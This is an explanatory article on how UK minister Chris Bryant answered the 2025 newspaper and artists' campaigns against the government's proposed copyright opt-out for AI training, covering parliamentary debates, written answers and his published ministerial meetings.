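# Chris Bryant's response to artists' campaigns against the AI copyright opt-out, 2025

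## The opt-out proposal and the two campaigns against it

In December 2024 the UK's Labour government proposed changing copyright law so that companies could train AI systems on books, songs, films, news articles and other copyright works unless the owners opted out. Newspapers, musicians, writers and film-makers campaigned against the proposal in the first half of 2025, and Chris Bryant was one of the ministers who had to answer them. The government gave up the opt-out as its preferred policy in March 2026, but it had still not set out what regulation it wanted instead when the chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote to ministers that October (*AI and copyright*, 2026).

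Bryant, the Labour MP for Rhondda and Ogmore, was a minister from July 2024 to September 2025 in both of the departments that jointly published the copyright proposal. In the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) he was minister for the creative industries, arts and tourism, under the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) he was minister for data protection and telecoms, under Peter Kyle. He then became trade minister, and Ian Murray took over both of his old jobs. Since July 2026 Bryant has been Northern Ireland Secretary in Andy Burnham's cabinet.

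### What UK law allows

Anyone who copies a copyright work in the UK needs the owner's permission, usually a licence, unless an exception applies. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers training an AI model download a dataset, convert it into a usable format and run it through the model, and they may make copies at each step. The closest exception is the one for text and data mining, in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, but it covers only non-commercial research, so a company building a commercial chatbot cannot rely on it. A researcher with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis, but infringes copyright by passing the copy on, or using it for anything else, without the owner's authority.

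Developers and copyright owners still disagreed about how this applied to AI training. Some developers argued that existing exceptions, including one for temporary copies, already covered their work in the UK. The largest firms told the government that they trained their main models abroad, usually in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens applies. American courts can excuse unlicensed copying as "fair use", case by case, and dozens of lawsuits there depend on whether AI training qualifies.

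The first British ruling came in 2025, after the campaigns, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI. The High Court held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy under UK law, but only if it contained or reproduced the works, and the judge found no evidence that Stability's model did. Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

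### The consultation and its four options

The consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Starmer's Labour government launched it, as the label on the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page shows. The Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024) argued that the existing position suited nobody. Creators often could not tell whether their work was in a training dataset, let alone charge for it. Leading developers trained their models overseas, out of reach of UK copyright law, while small British firms that could not move abroad carried the legal risk. Ministers did not want to wait several years for the courts to settle the matter.

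They put forward four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is.
- **Option 1:** require a licence in every case, and apply the rule to firms that offer services in the UK but train elsewhere.
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception that lets anyone mine copyright works for any purpose, with few or no restrictions, as Singapore does.
- **Option 3:** create an exception for any purpose, including commercial use, but let owners reserve their rights, and make developers more open about what they train on.

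In the UK government's *Summary assessment of options*, officials marked option 3 as preferred. They thought doing nothing would prolong the uncertainty. In their view, compulsory licensing would leave the UK less competitive than the EU and the US, might keep some of the most capable models off the British market, and might not produce many more licences. They thought a broad exception would take away copyright owners' control and chance of payment, and might be hard to reconcile with international copyright treaties.

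Option 3 resembled the EU's existing rule. A developer could copy any work to which it had lawful access, including anything openly available on the web, unless the owner had reserved the rights in an agreed machine-readable form. Copying a reserved work without a licence would still infringe copyright. The Intellectual Property Office gave the example of a news publisher that reserves everything it prints and then sells licences to AI companies. Developers would use the exception mainly for lower-value material whose owners had not reserved it.

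The plan depended on tools that were not ready. More than half of news publishers already blocked the main AI crawlers with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. But the office conceded that the available tools had "significant technical limitations" and that too few developers had adopted common standards. A reservation attached to one copy of a song would not affect other copies online, and officials asked what developers should have to do about those. Under the European precedent, it was often unclear what counted as a valid reservation or whether the rule had led to more licensing.

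For these reasons the government said it would not introduce the exception without effective transparency and reservation measures. Bryant (2024) made the same point in his written statement opening the consultation, telling MPs that the combination needed "a workable technical system of rights reservation". In that statement he wrote of owners who "reserve their rights" and did not use the word "opt-out". He continued to prefer the term "rights reservation".

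### The AI developers' case

Developers wanted an exception because training takes billions of examples, which are easier to get in other countries. The government shared this concern. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. lawmakers back artists’ protest against government plans* that ministers hoped clearer rights to training data would draw AI investment to Britain and help start-ups there.

Smaller companies had a stronger claim than large ones to be harmed by the existing law. A large American company can train its models wherever the rules suit it, but a British start-up is more likely to adapt an existing model with a specialist dataset, for uses such as medical diagnosis or legal research, and will probably do that work in the UK. The trade body techUK told the government that its smaller members struggled to get large amounts of data. The BioIndustry Association, three-quarters of whose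 members are small or medium-sized firms, reported uncertainty about the terms on which they could use datasets.

Some developers also denied that a trained model holds anyone's work. Google described its models to the government as networks of "learned relationships", not databases, and copyright has never protected facts, ideas or general patterns. Copyright owners disagree, and models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Even if Google is right about the finished model, developers still copied works to train it, and an exception would have covered that copying.

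Biga (2026) makes a later and fuller version of the argument in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for. He argues that countries which restrict mining lose the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture, and that creators are still protected when a system's output copies their work. He supports an opt-out, provided that the reservations are standardised and machine-readable. He is also blunter than the British government was about balance, saying that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners and that no set of rules gives both sides the most they could have. His point about outputs does not address the creators' main fear, which is that a system trained on their work will compete with them without copying any one piece of it.

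Some in the technology and research sectors were also dissatisfied with Option 3. They told the government that it would be more restrictive than the rules in rival countries and so would not bring AI training to Britain.

### Make It Fair

Copyright owners had organised before the consultation opened. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Principles and Statement*, dated 16 December 2024, called for a licensing market based on respect for copyright. The coalition's members included the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Daily Mail's owner, Getty Images and the Society of Authors. Within days it had rejected the proposed exception, arguing that developers should have to ask permission rather than leave owners to opt out (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

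The Make It Fair campaign took that argument to the public on 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, organised the campaign with the backing of the Society of Editors, according to Nation.Cymru. National and regional daily papers ran the same cover wrap and gave over their website home pages to the campaign, and weekly titles followed over the next week. In the cover text, which appears in ALPSP's *Make it Fair* (2025), the campaign accused the government of changing the law "to favour big tech platforms" so that they could use British work "without our permission or payment". A QR code linked to a page where readers could write to their MP.

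The i Paper's *Every UK national newspaper prints identical front page* slightly overstated how many papers took part. Maher (2025), in *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition*, found that the Financial Times and the Racing Post had kept their own front pages, though the FT's policy chief had already told Parliament that the plan would be "a huge mistake". The campaign still united the Guardian, the Mail, the Sun and the Mirror, which rarely agree.

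The campaign wanted ministers to drop the exception and uphold existing law, so that AI companies would have to buy licences. Owen Meredith, the News Media Association's chief executive, said Britain already had "gold-standard copyright laws" and that the government only needed to affirm that they applied to AI. He also asked for transparency requirements so that creators could find out when a company had used their work.

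Opponents objected that an opt-out would put the burden on copyright owners. Copyright is automatic, so an author does not have to register a novel or put a notice on it to stop other people copying it. An opt-out would reverse that for AI training by treating silence as consent. The Sun compared it to leaving a note asking a gang of jewel thieves not to take the gold. Publishers added that contacting every AI company to refuse would be impractical, and a freelance illustrator or songwriter would be less able to do it than they were. Owners also did not trust companies to respect a refusal. The Media Leader's *UK creative industries call on government to ‘make it fair’* (2025) reported that Sajeeda Merali, who runs the Professional Publishers Association, had told MPs that AI platforms were already ignoring opt-outs.

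The economic argument concerned the new market for licensing work to AI companies. Some publishers were already selling access to their archives, and the coalition believed Britain could lead in this trade if owners kept control, since few companies will pay for what the law lets them take. The campaigners also argued that AI would eventually suffer, because developers need a supply of good new writing, music and pictures, and people who are not paid will produce less of it. They had some evidence that licensing could work under the existing law. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. Very few AI developers, however, had approached smaller record labels.

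Campaigners put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at more than £120 billion a year. The i Paper reported £126 billion, and the government's consultation paper gave £124.8 billion. These figures measure the whole sector, including advertising and video games, and are not estimates of what the opt-out would have cost.

The cover text was also unfair to the proposal, because it left out the owners' right to refuse and the promise of more openness from developers. The Telegraph made a worse error in an editorial that Evelegh reproduced in part in *Speaking with one voice*. It told readers that owners would need a licence to opt out, which the consultation paper did not require. The objection about the missing tools was much harder to dismiss, and others in Parliament took it up the next day. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, urged the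 government not to introduce an opt-out before the technology to enforce one existed.

Musicians held their own protest on the day of the front pages. More than 1,000 of them, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. Maher reported that its twelve one-word track titles, read in order, form a demand that ministers not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies.

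### The open letter to the Prime Minister

By May the argument had moved to Parliament. Opponents of the copyright plan in the House of Lords saw the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill as a chance to legislate without waiting for the consultation's results. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords, led them. In January peers had passed her amendments, which would have applied UK copyright law to AI companies wherever they were based. Her May version focused on transparency and would have made AI companies tell copyright owners which individual works they had used.

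Both Houses must agree on the text of a bill before it can become law. When they differ, the bill goes back and forth between them until one side gives way or they find a compromise, a stage that MPs and peers call ping-pong. The Data Bill reached this stage on 12 May 2025.

More than 400 artists, executives and organisations published an open letter on Saturday 10 May, two days before that vote. Beeban Kidron's *Creative titans and industry leaders urge the Prime Minister* (2025) reproduces the full letter and its signatories. They included Paul McCartney, Elton John, Kate Bush, Dua Lipa, Coldplay, Kazuo Ishiguro, Tom Stoppard, Ian McKellen and Antony Gormley. The National Theatre, the Royal Shakespeare Company and the heads of News UK, the Telegraph and several record companies also signed. So did the chief executive of the Financial Times, although his paper had not taken part in the shared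 front pages in February.

In a letter that ended "Our work is not yours to give away", the signatories asked Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, to accept the Kidron amendment. They described themselves as early adopters of technology who did not oppose progress, and as suppliers whom AI companies need as much as they need energy and computing skills. They wrote that if their work were given away to "a handful of powerful overseas tech companies", they would lose future income and the country would lose its standing as a creative power.

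Kidron set out the legal reasoning in her press release, arguing that copyright law was not broken but that "you can't enforce the law if you can't see the crime taking place". An owner who does not know that a company has copied a book cannot sue, and has little to bargain with. Once companies had to disclose what they used, the risk of a lawsuit would push them towards buying licences. In April, Oyama (2025) had made the same case to independent television and film producers in *AI & Your Copyright*, saying that disclosure would let them spot infringement and then negotiate a fair deal.

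Many of the same people supported both campaigns, and Make It Fair continued into May, when its supporters held a reception in Parliament on the 13th, according to the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair campaign rally of Parliament*. But the February campaign opposed the opt-out, which was still only a proposal, and ministers could meet its main demand by withdrawing the proposal. The May letter's signatories asked for a new legal duty in a bill already close to becoming law. The letter does not contain the phrase "opt-out", and a transparency duty could have existed with or without an opt-out. In December, ministers had called greater transparency "a prerequisite" for their plan, so they and the signatories disagreed mostly about timing and method.

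The Lords backed Kidron on 12 May by a majority of 147, and MPs overturned the vote two days later. That Sunday, John told the BBC that he felt "incredibly betrayed" and called the government "absolute losers", Music Week's *Elton John calls government 'absolute losers' over AI proposals* reported. He said that letting AI companies use artists' work without payment was theft, and that young artists lacked the means to fight big technology firms.

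## What Bryant said to the campaigners

Bryant never disputed how serious the matter was for creators. On 18 December 2024, the day after the consultation opened, he told the Commons that the many people who had called AI an existential question for the creative industries were right. The Independent's *Minister reads out AI-generated Adele lyrics to draw attention to copyright risks* reported that he called it an "existential threat", which is a little stronger than his actual words.

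Bryant had prepared by trying out some AI tools. One had written a song in the style of Adele, and he read part of it to MPs. He said it was "sort of Adele" but not right, and asked whether the singer or her record label knew that her lyrics had gone into it. Another had produced a "shockingly bad" imitation of the painter Bridget Riley's work, and he asked whether Riley had received any money. He had also posed online as various musicians and artists to see how they would keep their work out of AI training, and had found it extremely difficult.

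The campaigners could have used all of these examples themselves, but they disagreed with Bryant about the remedy. In the UK government statement, he defended the consultation's package of transparency, rights reservation and a conditional exception. He thought it offered "a potential win-win solution", in which creators would gain control and income and developers could train lawfully in Britain. Like the officials who had assessed the options, he warned that requiring permission in every case might keep foreign models out of the UK, and he added that this would hurt creative firms too.

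John Whittingdale, a former Conservative culture secretary, asked Bryant to legislate on transparency regardless of what happened to the other proposals. Bryant replied that ministers had put forward a package so that both sides would gain. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked for an example of an opt-out that had worked for creators, Bryant admitted that there were none, although his preferred policy needed one, and said he wanted to change that.

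He also asked MPs to give up the "false dichotomy" between opting in and opting out. If reserving rights became easy enough, he said, opt-out "might look remarkably like opt in". That could be true only for a songwriter who knew about the system and used it.

In February 2025 Bryant spoke at LEAD, the Advertising Association's annual conference. The government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan the month before, and creative businesses feared that it would override copyright to pursue growth. Decision Marketing's *Bryant insists UK won’t sacrifice copyright for AI boom* reported that he called intellectual property one of the main things Britain sold and said a strong copyright system had to let people control their work and earn from it. But he still believed in the compromise, and The Media Leader quoted him as saying that Labour saw "a possibility that there's a win-win".

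### His answers to Make It Fair

Bryant does not appear to have replied to Make It Fair by name. His closest reply came in December, before the campaign existed, during questions on the UK government statement. The Conservative MP John Cooper, a former journalist, asked whether he shared the News Media Association's concerns and would protect its members under existing law straight away. "Well, no," Bryant said, adding that it was a thorny question that needed a technical solution. The association organised the campaign's shared front pages two months later.

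Bryant responded to the campaign's arguments in written answers and in the Commons. When asked whether his department had discussed with AI developers ways of paying creators, he replied on 6 March that the consultation had covered all these matters, which hardly answered the question. The reply appears in *Arts* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that reprints the parliamentary record.

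In a fuller answer on 13 March, published in Parallel Parliament's *Arts and Copyright* (2025), Bryant accepted the "basic principle" that owners should control their work and be able to seek payment for it. He wrote that the law already let them prevent its use, but that doing so could be very difficult with AI, especially for individual creators. He agreed with Make It Fair about what the law was but, unlike the campaign, did not think affirming it would be enough.

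Bryant had a point, since a minister's statement that an illustrator is in the right does little for her if she has no money for lawyers. But he offered creators little else. On 8 April he told Parliament that it would be inappropriate for the government to give them legal advice, and on 7 May he said it had no plans to assess the merits of legal aid for those who wanted to take legal action against technology firms.

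Bryant made his clearest promise at culture questions, apparently on 3 April. The Conservative MP Roger Gale compared AI training to breaking into the Speaker's house and stealing the draft of his memoirs. Bryant answered that copyright law stood firmly behind the creative industries and that any change would go ahead only if it brought them "more control and more remuneration", according to The Independent's *Government AI plans depend on ‘more remuneration’ for creatives, says minister*. On 3 April, Nandy told John Whittingdale more bluntly that if the plan did not work for creatives, "we will not do it". Whittingdale has published her assurance on his website.

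Bryant's assurances allowed ministers to drop the policy, but he did not concede the campaign's main point. Under his test, the government could still have introduced an opt-out if it judged that creators as a whole would earn more. The campaigners wanted each owner to make that decision.

### The Westminster Hall debate

Bryant replied at greater length on 23 April, in a debate that the Labour MP James Frith had secured in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP and musician, said the government had managed to upset everybody from Thom Yorke to Rupert Murdoch.

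Bryant began with what he thought they all agreed on, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property* (2025). He said that creators deserved to be paid and that training a language model on pirated material was "patently wrong". He declared an interest, because newspapers had reported that his own writing was in the Library Genesis dataset of pirated books that Meta had used. In a written answer on 12 May, he called the unauthorised use of copyright works unacceptable, particularly on an industrial scale, but the government had no plans to assess how Meta's use of the dataset had affected British creators.

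Bryant also said that creators were not luddites and that nobody in government thought they were. He had recently visited Ninja Theory, a video games company in Cambridge that used AI all day, every day. He said creators' worries about future income were legitimate. He described artists who had written to him after posting pictures online to advertise themselves. He said they did not know where they stood under existing law and could not use robots.txt to block crawlers without disappearing from the internet.

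Near the end, he told MPs that the Data Bill contained no opt-out clause, so there was none to remove. That was accurate, but it did little to help the campaigners, because the opt-out was in the consultation and the government had not withdrawn it. Complete Music Update's *Chris Bryant tells MPs he’s “determined” to make AI and copyright compromise* (2025) took his speech as a sign that ministers still favoured the opt-out. He conceded to Frith that the technology to make the opt-out work did not exist, then said he was determined to get it built. He finished by promising, in a biblical allusion, not to "sell our birthright for a mess of pottage".

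### His answers to the open letter

Bryant does not seem to have mentioned the open letter of 10 May by name either, though he spoke about its subject several times that month. On 7 May, he represented both of his departments in the Commons. He first answered questions for DCMS about American film tariffs. During that session, Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, spoke of him sacrificing the creative industries "on the altar of AI". He then took the Data Bill through its next stage for DSIT.

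In that second debate, Bryant complained that people kept telling him the law was certain while also asking him to change it. "Those two things cannot be true at the same time," he said, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). But both can be true, because Kidron wanted disclosure so that owners could enforce a law that was already clear.

Bryant gave evidence to Dinenage's committee on 13 May, and MPs quoted it back to him the next day. Dinenage recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* that he had told them the best AI is built on premium content and that "you can't get premium content without paying for premium content". The Labour MP Paul Waugh remembered him saying that it was not for ministers to give away other people's labour to third parties for free. The open letter had ended with almost the same thought three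 days earlier. Bryant may not have had the letter in mind, but he was now very close to its signatories on the principle. He told the Commons that he stood by everything he had said to the committee.

Bryant also gave his strongest description of creators' fears in the debate of 14 May (Parallel Parliament, *76 Chris Bryant debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, 2025). He said many of them felt they were living through "a kind of apocalyptic moment" and thought their careers were "disappearing in front of their faces". He said "I get that anxiety" about their worries for the future, and added "100%". He even had some sympathy with the Kidron amendment, because a lone artist, unlike Getty Images, could not afford to go to court.

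But Bryant would not accept the amendment, and he could not say when the government would respond to the consultation or legislate. Simon Hoare, a Conservative MP, did not doubt that Bryant took the matter seriously, but told him that all this was "rather cold comfort" to people facing the problem that day.

Dinenage thought the government had caused much of the alarm. She said DSIT had published an AI strategy that presented the opt-out as a way to help the AI industry grow, and the consultation had then named it as the preferred option. "Words matter; what we say matters," she told Bryant, adding that panic had now set in.

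Bryant replied that he had been keen to avoid the term "opt-out". Ministers had written of "rights reservation" because the package depended on giving creators more control through technical measures. He acknowledged that some people would think he was splitting hairs. That criticism seems fair, because the rule would have been the same under either name. Dinenage was also complaining that ministers had announced their preferred outcome before creators had given their views, and a gentler name did not address that.

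### The retreat from the opt-out

By the time of that exchange, Bryant was arguing for the package less confidently than he had in December. The Observer had quoted a source close to Kyle saying the opt-out was no longer Kyle's preferred option, only one of several under consideration. Two Labour MPs, Alison Hume and Anneliese Midgley, asked Bryant about the government's position, and Midgley wanted him to confirm the report in Parliament.

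Bryant was no longer recommending the opt-out, but in the Commons he would not go as far as an unnamed source had gone in a newspaper. He returned to the package and its conditions, and said that ministers were "open-minded" about the 11,500 responses and would assess the economic effects of every option. In a written answer the same day, he repeated that they would decide nothing until they had a practical plan.

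Kyle went further on 22 May, when a Labour MP asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned the opt-out. He replied that he had gone into the consultation believing it could bring both sides together, but "I now accept that that is not the case", as Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records. He also regretted naming a preferred option, because it had made some people think he had taken a side before they could put their case, in effect accepting Dinenage's criticism of eight days earlier. He used the expression "opting out", which Bryant had been trying to avoid.

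Kyle made the admission that afternoon while Bryant was in the chamber. On 3 June, Bryant told MPs that ministers had heard the reaction to their preferred option, then read out Kyle's sentence, "to quote him precisely", but did not add a similar admission of his own. Westminster Brief published the passage. A week later, Bryant said that he, Nandy and Kyle had all "moved" since the Bill was introduced.

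Neither Kyle nor Bryant had quite ruled out the opt-out. On 3 June Bryant was still telling MPs that the consultation responses were more varied than people presumed, though he did not claim that everyone wanted the government's plan. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the government was having "a genuine reset moment".

Bryant also changed how he talked about the existing law. In December he had said its application to AI training was "fiercely disputed" and cited legal certainty as one reason for the consultation. In April he declined to repeat "the line" about certainty. When Whittingdale reminded the Commons on 22 May that Bryant had talked about uncertainty, Bryant replied that Whittingdale must have missed the several debates in which he had said there was none. On 3 June Bryant said the government considered copyright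 law clear.

Legal uncertainty had been one of the main arguments for a copyright exception. Once Bryant had agreed that the law was clear and that AI companies should pay for what they used, the case for the opt-out rested mostly on the fear that developers would train their models elsewhere. He could still have believed that the law was in dispute, since people do dispute clear laws.

### "This is not an AI Bill"

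On 10 June Bryant also complained to MPs about press coverage of the Data Bill. He said the Guardian had described it as an "AI Bill" that would allow technology companies to use copyright material, and that a presenter on the BBC's *Today* programme had repeated the claim. *Today* had apologised and corrected it. "This is not an AI Bill", he said, and it did not propose to change copyright "in any regard whatsoever".

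Bryant was right that the Guardian and *Today* had made a mistake. They had confused the Bill, which did not give AI companies permission to use anything, with the consultation. Ministers were partly responsible because they had run the two at the same time, and Kyle had expressed regret on 22 May for the way they overlapped.

Bryant sometimes claimed too much. His written answer of 6 June said that the Bill contained no provisions relating to copyright law and AI, but by then it required the government to assess its options on AI and copyright and report to Parliament. Bryant himself had moved an amendment on 7 May to the Bill's title, the opening summary of what it covers, adding that it would "make provision about works protected by copyright" and the development of AI systems. The Commons approved it without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025).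 His narrower claim in the Commons on 3 June, that "not a single word of copyright law" would change, was correct.

That should have reassured anyone who feared in February that Parliament was about to weaken copyright. It helped the people who signed the May letter much less, because they were asking for a change. Dinenage told Bryant on 3 June that copyright law was robust but that AI companies were ignoring it. A week later Julian Smith, another Conservative, said that the industry was desperate because its intellectual property was "being stolen day by day", and asked for a timetable. Bryant replied that Smith knew he would not get one.

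### Art and human contact

Bryant ended his opening speeches in both June debates by talking about art. On 3 June he said he understood why people in the creative industries feared for their jobs, then offered "one corrective". At the end of *The Winter's Tale*, King Leontes touches what he takes to be a statue of his dead wife and finds it is warm. Everyone in the theatre knows the statue is an actress, Bryant said, but the moment still brings tears to their eyes because it is "human to human".

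On 10 June, Bryant told MPs that creativity needed a connection between one human being and another, and that he did not think "for a single instant" that this would change. He said people were surrounded by more human creativity than any earlier generation, and that almost twice as many had gone to the theatre the previous year as to a Premier League match.

Actors and live musicians may find that argument convincing. It helps illustrators and composers of background music less, because their audiences never meet them and may not know their names. It also leaves out the question of payment, since people could keep preferring human work while companies trained on it without paying. Bryant had put that question well in December, when he read out the imitation Adele song and asked whether the real Adele knew.

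## Bryant's meetings with the creative industries

In April 2025 an MP asked which organisations culture ministers had spoken to about the consultation since September 2024. Bryant replied on 28 April without naming any. He wrote in the reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that ministers had met "numerous stakeholders", some individually and some at roundtables. He referred the MP to the government's quarterly lists of ministerial meetings for details.

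Each entry in those lists gives a date, a name and a few words about the purpose, but not what anyone said. The lists also contain mistakes. DCMS (2025) dates one of Bryant's meetings to January 2023, eighteen months before he became a minister. That list covers most of the consultation period but is dated 26 June 2025, so the MP may not have been able to use it in April.

### The published record

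Between July 2024 and September 2025, DCMS listed 19 meetings under Bryant's name that were about AI and copyright, or AI and intellectual property.

| Date | Whom he met | Kind of meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, Amazon, techUK and others | AI roundtable |
| 17 September 2024 | UK Music, the Publishers Association, the News Media Association, Equity and others, with OpenAI | Creative roundtable |
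| 19 December 2024 | Music companies and trade bodies; publishers, authors, artists and performers; screen, games and picture companies; news organisations | Four creative group meetings |
| 27 January 2025 | Getty Images | Single, creative |
| 4 February 2025 | "Creative Industry Working Group" | Creative roundtable |
| 5 February 2025 | "AI Developers Working Group" | AI roundtable |
| 13 February 2025 | Kate Mosse and David Furnish | Call, creative |
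| 25 February 2025 | Fairly Trained | Single, certification body |
| 20 March 2025 | Stability AI | Single, AI |
| 22 May 2025 | James Graham, playwright | Single, creative |
| 2 June 2025 | Rocket Entertainment | Single, creative |
| 3 June 2025 | Vivendi, the French media group | Single, creative |
| 11 June 2025 | Charisma ai | Single, AI |
| 11 June 2025 | Animated Technologies | Single, technology |
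| 23 June 2025 | Stability AI | Single, AI |
| 25 June 2025 | Publicis Media, an advertising group (AI and copyright was one of several topics) | Single, creative |

Twelve of the 19 meetings were with creative people or organisations, and five were with AI companies and their allies. The other two, with Fairly Trained and Animated Technologies, do not clearly belong to either group. The table leaves out four meetings in November 2024 with Sony, Warner, Universal and the independent label group Beggars, because DCMS listed their subject as AI in general, along with music streaming and growth.

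On 18 December 2024, during questions on the UK government statement, Bryant told the Labour MP Paul Waugh that he would have "endless meetings" with people from the creative industries. He said UK Music had already been in touch several times in the previous 24 hours. The next day he held four meetings, each with seven to ten organisations.

Creative organisations therefore had good access to Bryant, but he was not the only minister involved. Kyle ran DSIT, the department responsible for AI. DSIT (2025) listed him meeting the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, all on 10 February, to discuss AI policy. That quarter, he had one meeting on copyright with the creative industries, a roundtable on 10 March. DSIT listed no meetings on copyright under Bryant's name between January and September 2025. His work at the department was mostly on broadband, mobile networks and space.

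Bryant mostly met creators and AI developers separately. In September 2024 he saw them at different roundtables on the same day, and in February he met them on consecutive days. The one apparent exception is OpenAI, which DCMS listed among fourteen creative bodies in September. Either OpenAI attended that meeting or DCMS recorded its name under the wrong entry.

Bryant's February entries do not list the members of the two "working groups". Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, has entries that name attendees on the same two days, probably at the same meetings. About 20 creative bodies attended on 4 February, including the News Media Association, the National Union of Journalists and the Association of Photographers. The next day's attendees included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Because the meetings were separate, songwriters' representatives could not question developers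 about their training data, and developers could not explain to publishers why they found licensing impractical.

### Elton John and the campaign organisers

None of the entries names Elton John, Paul McCartney or Dua Lipa, but Bryant did talk to people close to John. John's husband, Furnish, joined the February call with the novelist Kate Mosse. DCMS described Furnish and Mosse as "high profile individuals who have spoken publicly on the issue". Bryant also met John's company, Rocket Entertainment, two weeks after John had attacked the government on the BBC. DCMS did not say who represented the company, so it is unclear whether John attended. Eight days after that meeting, the SNP's Pete Wishart suggested to MPs that they lock John and Kyle in a room together.

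Bryant had met the organisers of Make It Fair before their campaign began. The News Media Association attended the creative roundtable in September 2024 and the news meeting on 19 December, along with the Guardian, the Telegraph, the Financial Times and the owners of the Mail and the Sun. After the shared front pages, Kyle rather than Bryant met the association about copyright. DSIT dated that meeting 7 April and listed more than a dozen newspaper companies as also attending, including the Barnsley Chronicle. Bryant's nearest equivalent was a meeting on online advertising on 6 May, for which DCMS listed "News Media UK", presumably the same association, among those present.

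On 25 February, the day of the front pages, Bryant met Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies whose training data is licensed. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, organised the silent album released that day, but the entry for the meeting does not say whether he attended. Bryant and the group discussed whether an opt-out, the weakest part of the government's plan, could work.

Beeban Kidron, who published the open letter of 10 May, does not appear in Bryant's entries. This is weak evidence that they did not meet, since the lists are mainly for meetings with outside organisations and she sits in the Lords. Bryant told MPs about his talks with publishers at the London Book Fair and his visit to the games company Ninja Theory, but neither appears under his name in either department's lists for the first half of 2025.

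### What publishers and creators told him

According to Parallel Parliament, Bryant told MPs in the Westminster Hall debate of 23 April that every publisher he spoke to at the book fair was interested in licensing work to AI companies and wanted agreements with all the AI platforms. Some academic publishers told him they wanted AI to be as good as it could be, and that it would give better answers if it learned from reliable material. Bryant agreed and compared AI to a pipe, where what comes out depends on what goes in.

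He also said that many creative businesses already had licences, and that newspapers with paywalls had found them easier to arrange. This was awkward for his policy, because the sale of those licences depended on the existing law.

The individual creators who had written to Bryant wanted to know how they could enforce their rights in court as Getty Images could. Bryant told MPs that the British system of enforcement was robust but easier to use for "those who have lawyers and cash". As a partial answer, he mentioned collecting societies, which license work and collect payments for many creators at once. He also warned that musicians, photographers and writers enforced their rights in different ways, so one remedy would not suit them all.

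On 10 June, Bryant cited the enforcement chapter of the 1988 copyright act in the Commons and told MPs that copyright owners, not ministers, had to take infringers to court. This was correct, but individual creators had already told him that they did not know how to bring a case.

Bryant also met both sides in Getty's case against Stability AI. He met Getty in January, and Stability in March and again on 23 June, during the trial. DCMS listed AI and copyright as a topic of each meeting, but did not say whether they discussed the case.

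Bryant met a group of songwriters on 10 February, but DCMS recorded only that they discussed "issues related to songwriting". His June meetings with the big three record companies were about creators' pay, a subject that includes a long-running argument over how little musicians earn from streaming.

Bryant told the Commons on 14 May that roughly 40% of Britain's creative industries were tech businesses and that ministers needed to talk to many different kinds of AI company, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Four weeks later he met Charisma ai, a small British firm that makes AI characters for interactive stories. Such a company may want both cheap training data and strong protection for its own scripts.

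### The working groups

By June, Bryant wanted the AI sector and the creative industries to negotiate with each other. He told MPs on 10 June that "the single most important compromise" would be the one between them, and that this was the work of the next few months. The government would set up two working groups, one on transparency and one on technical solutions, both including creative businesses and AI companies.

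The transparency group had a difficult job. Bryant had said in April that it would be pointless for developers to dump a list of "millions or billions of URLs" on a website, because creators could hardly use it. He said the European Union had transparency rules but had not yet found a way to make them both proportionate and effective. The other group would look for the rights-reservation tool that his policy had always depended on. In April, he had hoped that Britain might have one in 12 to 18 months.

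Creators had seen a similar exercise fail under the previous Conservative government. The Intellectual Property Office had brought copyright owners and AI developers together to write a voluntary code of practice, but ministers announced in February 2024 that the two sides could not agree on one. A place in a working group also did not give creators the transparency duty that peers were demanding in the Data Bill. Wishart welcomed the idea of involving Parliament, but told Bryant on 10 June that the government's amendments still left out this duty.

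Bryant also promised a separate group of MPs and peers to act as "an informal sounding board" while ministers developed the policy. Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs, complained that the government had emailed the chairs of the culture and science committees about the group late on a Friday night, using an unmonitored inbox. An email to all MPs followed the next morning. She called this "hurried, breathless and not very courteous to the House". Her main objection was that select committees exist to scrutinise ministers and should not help make policy they would later have to examine.

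Bryant agreed with her about scrutiny and apologised for the emails. He offered to meet her and the two chairs within days to decide what form the group should take. According to Parallel Parliament, when the Labour MP Chris Vince asked whether the group would invite creators in, Bryant replied that they would be in the two working groups and that it was best to keep the parliamentarians separate.

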